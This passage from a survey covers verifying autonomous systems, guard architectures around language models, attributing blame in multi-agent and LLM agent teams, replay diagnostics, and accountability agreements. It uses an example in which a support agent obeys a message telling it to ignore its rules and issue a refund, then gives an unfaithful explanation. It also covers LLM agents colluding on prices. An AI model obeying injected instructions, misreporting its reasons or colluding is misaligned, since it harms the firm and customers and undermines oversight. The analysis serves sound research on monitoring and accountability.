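|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds directly to the surroundings | Autopilot | Proofs about control systems, runtime monitors, testing; model checking only of simplified versions |
| Rules | Follows explicit rules in normal situations | Rules of the air | Model checking, proof, automated code analysis, runtime monitors, testing |
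| Principles | Decides what to do when no rule fits, or when to break one | Airmanship | Model checking of the decision program, runtime "ethical governors", a few proofs |

The landing policy belongs to the principles layer, where the evidence is thinnest. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing this layer. In every layer, runtime monitors may detect a violation only after it has happened, so they are unsuitable for violations that must never occur.

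Fisher and colleagues suggest basing the checks on how people qualify for the same job. Simulations can replace a pilot's practical test, and scenarios can replace the written exam, since software could memorise the answers without being able to apply them. Pilots also learn which rules matter more. If a drone is going to crash, crossing a forbidden boundary to come down on empty land is better than respecting the boundary and coming down in a town. A certifier can formally verify such priorities if the software has an explicit component for them, but otherwise can only test the software in scenarios.

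Requirements that nobody tests in people are harder to specify. No rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice a missing wing, but software needs that requirement in writing. An automated air traffic controller could satisfy "keep the airspace free of conflicts" by grounding every flight, unless the specification includes a minimum amount of traffic.

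*Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) also calls for combining several methods. It adds that people need to know that a machine's decisions are for their benefit, not just that the machine is reliable, since a robot that intends harm is worse if it is reliable.

### Is validation of the whole system impossible?

Joseph Sifakis, one of the founders of model checking, doubts that such evidence can ever add up to a proof for the whole system. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) argues that the complexity of autonomous multi-agent systems "makes formal validation impossible". The agents react to surroundings that nobody can fully describe, and the system keeps changing. Many of the agents' components are neural networks, which engineers can only test, and tests can reveal faults but never show that there are none. Even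 choosing the hardest tests doesn't help much, because a driving system that copes with a complicated junction may fail at a simpler one. Sifakis also expects individually safe agents to behave badly together, and cites a fleet of self-driving cars that blocked a junction for hours while each followed its own program.

Fisher had already replied in workshop slides that verifying the rational agent shows what the system tries to do, and why, but not what it does. This concedes most of the objection. Sifakis accepts part of the reply, agreeing that if an agent's knowledge and norms are stored explicitly, researchers could in principle check whether it ever does something it knows to be forbidden.

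The two positions are compatible, but they still leave in dispute how useful a proof about the decision layer is. For a single aircraft it is quite useful, because it eliminates one source of error and lets investigators concentrate on the sensors, the plans or the policy. It is less useful when there are several agents. For example, if two aircraft in trouble both choose the nearest empty field, they can collide on landing even though each made the best choice by its own beliefs.

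A proof made before deployment can also go out of date. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) points out that such a proof is not enough for agents that learn, or for systems that new agents can join, and proposes that agents also check their own behaviour as they run.

### When a language model makes the decision

Fisher's reply assumes a decision-maker with explicit beliefs and plans, which a model checker can search. A large language model has no such list of beliefs or ranking of principles to check. Sifakis adds that people have to interpret the language model's inputs and outputs, so there is usually no exact definition of a correct answer to verify against.

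One response is to keep the verifiable part outside the language model. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture with three modules. A moral module uses explicit rules to work out which types of action are permissible. The language model then proposes an action of one of these types, and a guard blocks the proposal if it is not of a permissible type. A moral advisor outside the three modules, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, can correct the rules.

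One example is a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it. The assistant does nothing, and the guard allows this. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the moral module adds a rule requiring such reports, which takes priority over privacy.

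The patient then sends the message again and asks the assistant not to intervene. Nobody has ranked the new rule against the patient's wishes, so the moral module permits either calling for help or staying silent. The language model chooses between them, so the most important decision in the example is made by the one module whose reasoning nobody can verify. An aircraft with a gap in its policy would have a similar problem, but a model checker could at least list in advance what its agent would do.

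Jahn and colleagues accept that firm guarantees about the language model are "difficult or impossible" and hope to get them from the guard instead. The guard's guarantee would be narrower than the aircraft's property. It could ensure that no action it classifies as forbidden is carried out, but not that the assistant takes the best action available. Blocking is also better suited to prohibitions than to duties. If the language model never proposes the emergency call, no call will be made even if the guard rejects every other proposal, unless the designers give the guard its own fallback.

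The guarantee would also depend on some part of the system recognising the patient's message as a foreseeable risk, because otherwise the reporting rule never applies. Jahn and colleagues allow neural networks to help interpret such messages, and say that in some applications the guard's check may be "probabilistic at best". Misreading a message is equivalent to the case of the hikers in the long grass, and is probably a more common error, since people express distress in many ways.

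The design makes failures easier to trace. After a complaint, the moral module can check the action against those it permitted to determine whether its own rules were wrong or the language model broke them and the guard missed it. Prototypes exist for a language model and for a system that learns by trial and error, but Jahn and colleagues are still building the full architecture. They have not yet measured how reliably it follows its rules or how much it reduces the language model's performance.

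## Finding which agent caused a failure

After an accident with a single robot, an investigator can look separately at its sensors, its rules and its choice of action. With several agents, the investigator must first find out whose actions made a difference. Researchers have defined this exactly, but applying their definitions requires a complete model of what each agent could have done instead. Developers who run teams of LLM agents have no such model and work mostly from logs.

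### Who could have prevented it

An agent bears counterfactual responsibility for an outcome if it could have prevented the outcome, or made it less likely, by acting differently. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the agent must have had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. One of its examples is an accident involving Naumov's uncle, who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so only the uncle could have prevented the collision, by driving on. By this definition he alone was responsible, although he braked to obey the law.

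In a group, several agents may meet the definition, or none may. Suppose two factories can each pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. If both pollute, either could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible and each can blame the other. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility.

A responsibility gap is the opposite problem. Suppose Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance contest whose rules require a man and a woman in the same colour. They forget to coordinate, turn up in red, white and blue, and the judges disqualify them. None of the three could have guaranteed a match without knowing what the others would wear, so none of them is responsible. The poisoned and emptied canteen is another example.

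Having agents act in turn sometimes closes a responsibility gap. If Bob and Charles choose first and Ann sees both costumes, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a disqualification. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible and the gap is replaced by diffusion. In other cases no order helps. In many US states a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, but the board could not have guaranteed clemency because the governor might have refused. If the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent, nobody is responsible for the execution in this sense.

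A designer would want to find such problems before putting a procedure into use, but this is hard. Ruling out a gap means showing that for every harmful combination of actions there is an agent with an alternative that works for every choice by the agents after it. This pattern of "for every", "there is", "for every" puts the problem in a class called Π₃, and Jiang and Naumov prove that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Ruling out diffusion is a similar problem in the lower class Π₂. Surprisingly, ruling out both at once is also only in Π₂. These results hold even when each agent acts just once, in a fixed order, and they mean that no fast general method exists unless P = NP. They assume that a logical formula describes the harmful combinations. A full table of outcomes would be easier to check, but with 30 agents who each have two options, it would have over a billion rows.

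### Dividing responsibility with the Shapley value

A yes-or-no definition cannot say how much of an outcome is due to each agent. Many researchers use the Shapley value for this, a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine the agents joining a group one at a time in random order. Each agent's share is the average amount by which its arrival changes what the group can bring about:

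φᵢ = Σ [ |J|! (*n* − |J| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(J ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(J) ]

where

- φᵢ is the share of agent *i*;
- *n* is the number of agents;
- the sum runs over every group J that does not contain *i*, and |J| is the size of the group;
- *v*(J) is the result that group J can bring about;
- the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of J have joined when *i* arrives.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, applied the formula to simulated road accidents. In one of them, a car making a U-turn hits a motorcycle in the lane it is entering, and an SUV is travelling in the same lane. Suppose the car and the motorcycle both had to act differently to avoid the crash. Let *v*(J) be 1 if the vehicles in J could have avoided it while the others did what they actually did, and 0 if not. Then *v* is 1 for any group that contains both the car and the motorcycle, and 0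 for the rest. The car adds nothing when it joins an empty group or the SUV. It adds 1 when it joins the motorcycle alone, which has a weight of 1/6, or the motorcycle and the SUV, which has a weight of 1/3:

φ(car) = 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2

The motorcycle gets 1/2 by the same sum, and the SUV, which never adds anything, gets 0.

Now suppose that either the car or the motorcycle could have avoided the crash alone. The car then adds 1 only if it joins before the motorcycle, which happens in half of all orders, so the shares are the same as in the first case. Under the strict definition, however, nobody is responsible in the first case and both are in the second. The Shapley value does assign responsibility in the first case, but it doesn't distinguish the two cases. Niu and colleagues' account of the crash is unclear about which case applies. They say that the two vehicles needed to cooperate, but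 in their example the car avoids the motorcycle simply by stopping.

At each stage of the recorded accident, their full method calculates how likely a crash would have been if the vehicles in J had switched to their safest action, the others had acted as recorded, and everyone had driven as safely as possible from then on. For three vehicles on a road divided into eight cells, this took 88 seconds and 115 MB of memory. Two vehicles took three seconds or less. The computation required grows exponentially, so Niu and colleagues suggest first discarding any vehicle that could not have lowered the risk by itself. This makes larger cases manageable, but it could discard vehicles that could have prevented a crash only by acting together.

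The scores don't reflect traffic law. A motorcyclist riding straight ahead gets the same 0.5 as a driver who makes a U-turn in front of them, though an insurer would probably treat the two very differently.

### Responsibility when outcomes are uncertain

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the calculation to agents whose actions may fail. They take *v*(J) to be the lowest probability of the bad outcome that the other agents could achieve if the agents in J stuck to what they did. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. Neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If it had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. This gives four values:

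- If both cars stick to not braking, the probability of a crash is 1.
- If only the first does, the second brakes and the probability is 0.6.
- If only the second does, the first brakes and the probability is 0.2.
- If both brake, the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The shares are then

first car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The two cars' shares add up to 0.88. The missing 0.12 is the risk that would have remained if both cars had braked, and the formula assigns it to nobody. The first car has the larger share because it was more likely to be able to stop, so its failure to brake mattered more. This is reasonable as an account of causes, but it would be an awkward basis for compensation, because a manufacturer that fitted better tyres would owe more whenever its car failed to brake.

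Mu and Najib build the measure into a logic called PATL-SR, so that a model checker can test statements about it. Some statements bound a probability, for example that the two cars have a strategy that keeps the chance of a crash within two steps below 0.2. Others bound an agent's expected reward or degree of responsibility under a given strategy. The memory needed for checking grows only polynomially with the size of the model, as it does for the older logic that PATL-SR extends. The time can still grow exponentially, because the formula runs through every group of agents.

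The same measure can influence what agents choose to do. Mu and Najib give each agent the utility

*u* = expected reward − λ × degree of responsibility

where λ is the price of responsibility. A car with λ = 0 considers only its reward, which in this example depends on travel time and the cost of a crash to itself. A higher λ gives it an additional reason to brake. This is one way to make a program count a penalty as a cost. Mu and Najib show how to compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own, when the outcome in question is reaching or avoiding some state. Somebody still has to choose λ, and that is a value judgement like the ranking of harms in the aircraft's landing policy.

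All of this assumes that the model lists every action with its probabilities, and that agents choose actions based only on the current state. Mu and Najib do not offer it as a theory of moral responsibility.

### Reading the logs of LLM teams

Nobody can list in advance everything an LLM agent might write, let alone how likely each output is. After a failure, a developer has a log, which may contain dozens of messages between agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the fault in such logs. They collected 184 failures from 127 LLM multi-agent systems in the Who&When dataset, and human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for each. The step to find was the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

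To find the error, researchers tried giving a model the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Picking a step at random is right about 13% of the time on these logs, according to baselines in a later paper, so the models were barely better than chance at finding the step.

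Attribution was difficult partly because the Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received, such as its instructions or the messages it could see. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible for a developer to attribute reliably. They built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, with full records of 220 failures from three systems. An LLM agent that could search these records named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With the outputs alone, the same method scored about 54% and 17%.

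Those scores also depended on having the correct answer to the task the team had failed. Without it, they fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. In Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed set of agents, accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third, presumably because a bad plan looks sensible until something fails.

Both benchmarks depend on people reading logs and judging what went wrong. *Who&When Pro*, from July 2026, avoids this by creating the failures. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts one error and lets the run continue. If the run then fails, the cause is known. The pipeline produced 12,326 failures from 26 existing benchmarks.

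*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that runs an open-weight model over the log and trains a small network to recognise faulty steps from the model's internal activity. It found the right step more often than any other method tested, on all three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of failures in which each method's first choice of step was correct.

| Logs | Random choice | GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | ReCast |
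|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed teams | 16.4 | 32.0 | 45.4 |
| Who&When, hand-designed teams | 5.8 | 19.0 | 33.3 |
| TraceElephant, teams assembled for each task | 12.6 | 29.4 | 35.7 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.9 | 15.9 | 27.0 |
| Who&When Pro, text tasks | 25.7 | 63.6 | 91.4 |

The results in the last row are much better than the others for several reasons. ReCast trained on other failures from Who&When Pro for that test, but on a separate dataset for the first four rows. Random choice also does better on Who&When Pro, which means there are fewer steps to choose from. But GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with no special training for the task, also did better there, finding the right step in 64% of cases, against 32% or less on the naturally occurring failures. The inserted errors in Who&When Pro are probably easier to spot than errors a team makes by itself. The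 first four rows are therefore the better guide for a developer with a real failure.

A shortlist of steps is more useful than a single guess. On the TraceElephant teams assembled for each task, ReCast's top five included the right step in 78% of cases, which could save a person from reading most of the log. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model together with the software around it. The small model beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 percentage points at naming the agent on TraceElephant.

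### Running the failure again

A log records what happened before a failure, but not what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. An earlier study they cite classed failure to verify results as a common fault in LLM teams, but found it was also frequent in successful runs.

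The alternative is to go back to the suspect step, change it and run the system again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call looks like the culprit, but it only carried out a decision made one step earlier. Shah's program tests each step as follows:

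1. It restores what the agent had in front of it at that step, including its instructions, tools and messages.
2. It has the same model choose the step again, or substitutes a different action.
3. It runs the rest of the task many times, because the model's choices vary.
4. It compares how often the bad outcome occurs with what happened in the original run.

The third step can make a harmless action look like a cause. Suppose the agent would refuse the refund in half of all attempts. Rerunning the task from the order lookup gives the agent another chance to refuse, so it halves the number of refunds, just as rerunning from the refund decision would. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which another attempt still changes the outcome, which here is the decision to refund.

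Experiments like this can reveal causes that no transcript would show. In one that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, models received the same wrong claim either as their own earlier reasoning or as a message from a user or a tool. They openly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user or a tool. An agent that misses its own mistake may therefore be able to catch it in another agent's message, which is a reason to have agents check one another.

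A rerun is good evidence only if it starts from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a scripted program instead of a language model, in an environment where tools failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each and compared how the copies continued. Copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. When they restored that position too, the copies matched the original run for all 24 states. The task's final result never changed in these tests, so checking only the result would have missed the problem.

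Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore propose a reporting standard. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore a working copy of the system, change only that part of the history and let the agent continue. The claimant should also report how closely an unchanged copy reproduces the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measurement reported for any of the existing replay methods they examined, including Who&When Pro. A method that only reads logs could still meet the standard if its developers had validated it against failures whose causes were established by experiment.

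An exact match is often impossible with a commercial model because the provider's servers may return different answers to the same input. The standard then calls for repeated runs and a comparison of how often each result occurs. The world may also have changed. For example, deleting a mistaken payment from an agent's message history does not return the money, so the agent would continue from a history that no longer matches the bank balance. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for a similar reason, but this introduces a model gap because a simulated bank may not behave like a real one.

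So far, replay has brought only a small gain on TraceElephant. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% when Chen and colleagues let their log-searching agent rerun the system to test its diagnoses. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, these reruns covered only a few further steps. Other tools go further. DoVer, described in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), edits an intermediate state and then checks whether the failure goes away.

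### Is there one decisive step?

All these benchmarks assume that a single step is responsible for a failure, but they use different rules to identify it. For example, the manufacturer whose forecasting agent misread 10.5K units as 105K might also have had a reviewing agent that checked and approved the figure before the purchasing agent ordered the materials. Who&When would select the misreading, because it is the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. TraceElephant would select the reviewer's approval, because its rules treat an error as recoverable until the agent responsible for catching it fails to do so. Shah's program would select the purchase if the purchasing agent might have questioned the figure on another attempt. An accuracy score therefore partly depends on whether a method follows the same rule as the benchmark.

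Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong, and Shah tested an artificial case of this. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so the Who&When definition assigns it entirely to the earlier one. The Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step, very close to the correct answer.

If two mistakes are each enough to ruin the result, there may be no decisive step. Suppose one agent uses the wrong exchange rate and another, independently, leaves out a month of sales. Correcting only one mistake still leaves a wrong total, unless the rerun also fixes the other. This is the canteen puzzle again, and a benchmark that requires one answer for every log has no correct label for this case.

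Some failures come from the system or the task rather than from any agent's step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises a study of more than 1,600 logs, in which poor coordination and faulty system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes failures in a software-engineering benchmark caused by ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests or broken environments. Developers who treat these as the agent's mistakes misdiagnose the problem, and if they use the failures for training, the model learns from errors it did not make.

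People find the judgement difficult too. The Who&When annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their cases. TraceElephant's annotators had the full records, and their initial agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models' low scores for identifying the step therefore reflect disagreement about which step caused the failure, as well as the models' weakness.

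### Causing a failure and deserving blame

Even a perfect replay would show only which actions changed the outcome, not who is to blame. Naumov's uncle changed the outcome by braking at the yellow light, but few people would blame him for it. TraceElephant's rule about reviewers considers more than causation, because it depends on whose job it was to catch the error.

In the refund case, several changes would have prevented the loss. The agent could have refused, the customer could have left out the instruction to ignore the rules, or the firm could have required a person to approve large refunds. Investigators could confirm that each change works by replaying the case with it, but to decide which of the three parties ought to have acted differently, they would also need to know what each was obliged to do.

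The two purchasing agents that split an order for 18,000 are a similar case. Either could have kept the total under 10,000 by not ordering, so both are responsible by Jiang and Naumov's definition, although neither broke a rule. The calculation includes only the two agents, so it assigns no responsibility to the person who should have written the joint rule unless the investigator adds that person to the model.

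This may not matter much to a developer deciding what to repair, since the easiest effective change is often the right one whoever was at fault. It does matter when somebody has to compensate a customer, because an agent has no money. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

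## Software organisations in which agents must explain failures

Developers who trace a failure from logs usually start after the damage is done. They can instead program agents to report a failure, while the system is still running, to another agent that can repair it. *Accountability in multi-agent organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this that the group at the University of Turin has developed over several papers.

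Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues think sanctions do little good when an agent has tried its best. In an earlier paper, *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (2021), they give the example of an agent that cannot deliver a parcel because a fallen tree blocks the only road. Fining the agent would not clear the road, so the organisation needs the news to reach an agent that can.

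### Roles, tasks and agreements

The group works with JaCaMo, an existing platform for programming multi-agent systems. Its agents have explicit beliefs, goals and plans, like the agent that chose a landing site for the unmanned aircraft. A designer splits the organisation's overall goal into smaller goals and assigns these to roles. An agent that takes a role commits to its goals, and the organisation's software issues an obligation whenever one of them falls due. The agent can decide how to meet the obligation, or ignore it and risk a sanction.

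In standard JaCaMo, an agent can mark a goal as achieved but not as failed. In *Exceptions and Accountability for Robust Applications of JaCaMo*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues add operations for marking a goal as failed, for giving an account, and for releasing a failed goal so that work can resume.

The main addition is the accountability agreement, written AA(*x*, *y*, *r*, *u*), where

- *x* is the agent that must give the account;
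- *y* is the agent that may ask for it;
- *r* is the condition under which *y* may ask;
- *u* is the task that the account is about.

An agreement also specifies the form of the account, such as an error code or a number of items in stock. It can name a "treatment goal", a task that some agent must carry out once the account arrives.

The agreement is inactive until *r* occurs. After that *y* may ask, and a request obliges *x* to answer. Answering does not end the agreement, so *y* can ask again later. JaCaMo uses regimentation for requests, so a request fails if the agent making it has no right to ask or if *r* does not yet hold. But *x* can break its obligation to answer, as it can any other obligation.

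### A failed step on a building site

One of the group's worked examples is an organisation that builds a house. No other work can begin until a contractor has prepared the site, so the designer adds an agreement between the contractor and an engineer in case this step fails.

1. The contractor's plan for preparing the site fails, and the contractor marks the goal as failed.
2. The failure satisfies the condition in the agreement. In this agreement the request is automatic, so the organisation immediately obliges the contractor to give an account.
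3. The contractor supplies an error code, which stands for either flooding or archaeological remains.
4. The code determines which of two treatment goals the engineer is now obliged to pursue. The engineer has a plan for each.
5. After a flood, the engineer removes the water and releases the failed goal, and construction continues. If there are archaeological remains, the engineer removes them and resets the goal so that the contractor can try again.

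The engineer has little to decide here because the designer has already matched each code to a repair. Other agreements leave more decisions to the agent that receives the account. In an example with two lorry drivers, one may ask why the other is late. The answer gives a reason and a list of roads, and the program of the driver who asked decides whether to avoid them.

The repair for archaeological remains shows how a requirement gap can remain despite all this. In many countries, builders who find such remains must stop and report them. This organisation's only goal is a finished house, so it treats clearing the remains away as a success.

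### Accounts from agents that did not do the work

The agent that somebody asks is often not the one that did the work. In a bakery, a customer who wants to know about an order will ask Harold, the owner. But Mike kneads the dough, Bart heats the oven and bakes, and Sheila sells the bread. Baldoni and colleagues write the process as

(knead ∧ heat) · bake · sell

where ∧ means that both things must happen, in either order, and · means "before". Harold can answer for the baking only if a further agreement entitles him to ask Bart. The group proves that if some agent is responsible for every basic task, and the agreements form a tree that ends in those responsibilities, then a chain of agreements connects the customer to whoever did each part.

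The same notation defines a failure. After each event, a set of rules gives the part of the process that remains. Once Mike has kneaded the dough, heat · bake · sell remains. If the oven then breaks down for good, the remainder is 0, which means that nothing the agents do can complete the process. The account is the list of events that led to this point, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ. To make the process *u* robust against the breakdown, the designer adds an alternative ending:

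*u* ∨ (*e*₁ · … · *e*ₙ · repair)

Here ∨ means "or". Baldoni and colleagues prove that the extended process can finish properly after this failure, and that the account is available to the agent in charge of the repair.

The proof assumes that the repair succeeds. A designer can add a repair for a failed repair, and so on, but has to stop somewhere. The designer must also have anticipated the failure. The group calls these accounts "sound" because they come from agents in a position to know, but the agents may still lie or leave things out. For example, if the contractor flooded the site by breaking a water pipe, the code for flooding would be true, but the engineer would pump out the water without learning about the pipe.

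### What the group demonstrated

In *Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021) programmed a simulated factory cell in which five machines forge metal plates, and gave it three kinds of problem. When a delivery of plates is late, the robot that loads the press asks the feed belt how many plates are left. It slows production to 70% of normal speed if five to ten are left, slows it to 30% if two to four are left, and stops it if there are fewer. When a motor on the lifting table fails, the robot asks which one, so it can tell the repair staff. When a person comes near the press, the press slows down. The robot asks why it slowed and where the person is, then decides whether to stop everything.

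These programs show that the mechanism can be built and handles the cases its designers had in mind, but they do not measure how much it helps. The paper reports no significant computational overhead but gives no timings, and *Exceptions and Accountability* leaves further validation in real applications to future work. A more recent chapter in *Robust Multi-Agent Systems in JaCaMo*, by group member Tedeschi (2026), combines accountability with exception handling, a standard programming technique for errors that a designer has foreseen. It also relies on practical examples.

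### Agents that can question an account

Cranefield and Oren consider the Turin group's work a practical way to program the information phase of accountability, the first of three phases they take from research on public administration. The work lacks the other two phases, debate and judgment, so although a treatment goal can supply a remedy, nobody questions the account or judges the agent that gave it. This is adequate when one team designs all the agents and a list of events is enough explanation. Cranefield and Oren are interested in open systems, where agents from different owners may have different knowledge and follow different norms.

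In their example, several countries have sent robots and drones to a fictional earthquake. A supply robot heading to a group of wounded people blocks the path of a rescue robot. The supply robot gives way and takes another route, where it meets an obstacle that is not on its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens.

The human operator asks the supply robot for an account, and it provides its planned path. Asked why it did not go directly, it answers that the rescue robot was in the way. The operator checks this with the rescue robot, accepts the answer and asks why the supply robot did not request a new aerial map. The supply robot replies that a norm allows such requests only when the mission's priority is above five and the map is at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old.

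The operator lowers the age limit to one hour for all robots in earthquake zones and sends a large drone with the missing supplies. The operator also orders the mapping drones to fly more often for a week, postponing their maintenance checks to make time. A few days later, several mapping drones break down. The operator's supervisor holds the operator to account, finds that nobody consulted a maintenance technician, and makes consulting one compulsory.

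None of the robots was to blame. Each followed its norms, and the supply robot was right to give way, so better compliance by any one robot would not have prevented the delay. The fault was in a rule that made sense in places where the ground does not move. The questioning revealed this rule, and the remedy applied to robots that had nothing to do with the incident. The breakdowns that followed show that a remedy can cause another failure.

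To take part in such an exchange, an agent would need several abilities that the building contractor lacks:

- It must plan its work knowing that it may have to justify it, for example by preferring methods that count as good practice.
- It must record the situation at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons and the results.
- It must select what is relevant to the question, since a person cannot read the whole record.
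- It must answer questions about why it acted and about what it would have done in other circumstances.

An agent that asks others to account for failures must judge when it is worth asking. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi driver who estimates that a journey to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes. The passenger has no complaint if it takes 25, even though 20 was possible. If the taxi arrives 31 minutes late, the passenger has to weigh the trouble of an inquiry against what it might bring, such as compensation for a missed flight. The agent must also choose remedies that do not create excessive paperwork for everyone because of one failure, a problem Cranefield and Oren recognise from universities.

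Their paper is a research agenda, and they have not built such agents. They propose a simulated disaster as a testbed where researchers could test each ability separately before combining them. One proposed test is whether an account soundly explains the behaviour that others observed.

### When a language model gives the account

That test would be hard for LLM agents. A JaCaMo agent selects a plan because a particular event occurred and it held particular beliefs, and a programmer can have it report exactly those. An LLM agent explains an action by generating new text, with no guarantee that the text describes the computation behind the action. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the behaviour, and an explanation can be fluent, polite and consistent with the log without meeting that standard.

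The customer-support agent from the previous section issued a refund after a message told it to ignore its rules. If asked why, it might answer that the parcel had arrived late. The parcel may really have been late, so the delivery record would appear to confirm this explanation. A better check is to change one thing at a time and rerun the decision. If the agent still issues the refund when the parcel is on time, but not when the message is removed, its explanation was wrong.

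Debate between agents is of limited help in checking an agent's account of a failure. A second agent can notice that the account contradicts the record, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiments suggest it may be better at this than the agent that gave the account. But if the account is consistent with the record, further questions only produce more text from the agent that gave it. Cranefield and Oren suggest using language models as advisers in debates and judgments, and they list the models' tendency to make things up as one of the problems to study.

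The difficulty is mostly with agents' stated reasons. An engineer can check a report such as "The site is flooded" by going to look, so an organisation of LLM agents could use agreements like the Turin group's for reports of events, provided that something other than the reporting agent can check them. Software around the model can also record which messages it received and which tools it called. The agent's stated reasons are better treated as a hypothesis to test with a rerun.

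### An agent with nothing to lose

Even if the explanation is accurate and the agent was at fault, it is not obvious what holding the agent to account would involve. Cranefield and Oren argue that a rational agent will put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, in order to avoid sanctions. This works if its designers have made it treat sanctions as undesirable. An LLM agent has no money of its own to lose, though it may behave differently when its instructions mention a fine. The next section describes an experiment with fines and suspensions.

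The remedies that Cranefield and Oren collect from research on public services make the question more manageable. One is redress, which means putting the failure right. An agent can often do this itself, as the large drone did when it delivered the supplies. Another is a guarantee that the failure will not happen again. An agent can follow a corrected rule, but somebody with authority over the system has to approve it, as the operator did in the earthquake example. Two further remedies are compensation, which requires assets, and sanctions, which require the sanctioned party to have something it wants to keep.

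Cranefield and Oren also cite a distinction between soft accountability, where an institution has to answer questions, and hard accountability, where it can also be sanctioned or made to pay compensation. So an agent that loses nothing can still be accountable in the soft sense, which is useful because repairs and better rules depend mainly on the answers. Hard accountability needs a person or firm behind the agent.

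Businesses already separate doing work from answering for it. A common management chart lists, for each activity, the people who do the work and the one person who has the final say and answers for it. An agent could be among those who do the work. If a house is finished late, the buyer will want compensation from the building firm, and a contractor agent's error code will at most help the firm explain the delay.

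## A market experiment in which rules with penalties reduced collusion

An LLM agent cannot pay a fine itself, but a firm can instruct it to maximise the firm's profit, which a fine on the firm would reduce. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such fines could stop two of these agents from colluding. A written prohibition made little difference, but a system of warnings, fines and suspensions reduced severe collusion from half of all runs to one in eighteen.

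Firms collude when they hold back from competing with each other and profit at their customers' expense. They can do this without any agreement, by watching each other's behaviour, and economists call this tacit collusion. Competition law mostly targets agreements between people, so it may not cover programs that arrive at the same result on their own.

### Two firms and two goods

The market comes from an earlier study by Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. Two firms, each run by an LLM agent, sell goods A and B. In every round, both firms choose how much of each good to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of a good falls as the firms make more of it:

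*P* = α − *Q*/β

where

- *P* is the price;
- *Q* is the two firms' combined output of the good;
- α is the price at which nobody would buy any;
- β is the number of extra units that lowers the price by 1.

Lin and colleagues set α to 100 and β to 2. The first firm can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the second firm's costs are reversed.

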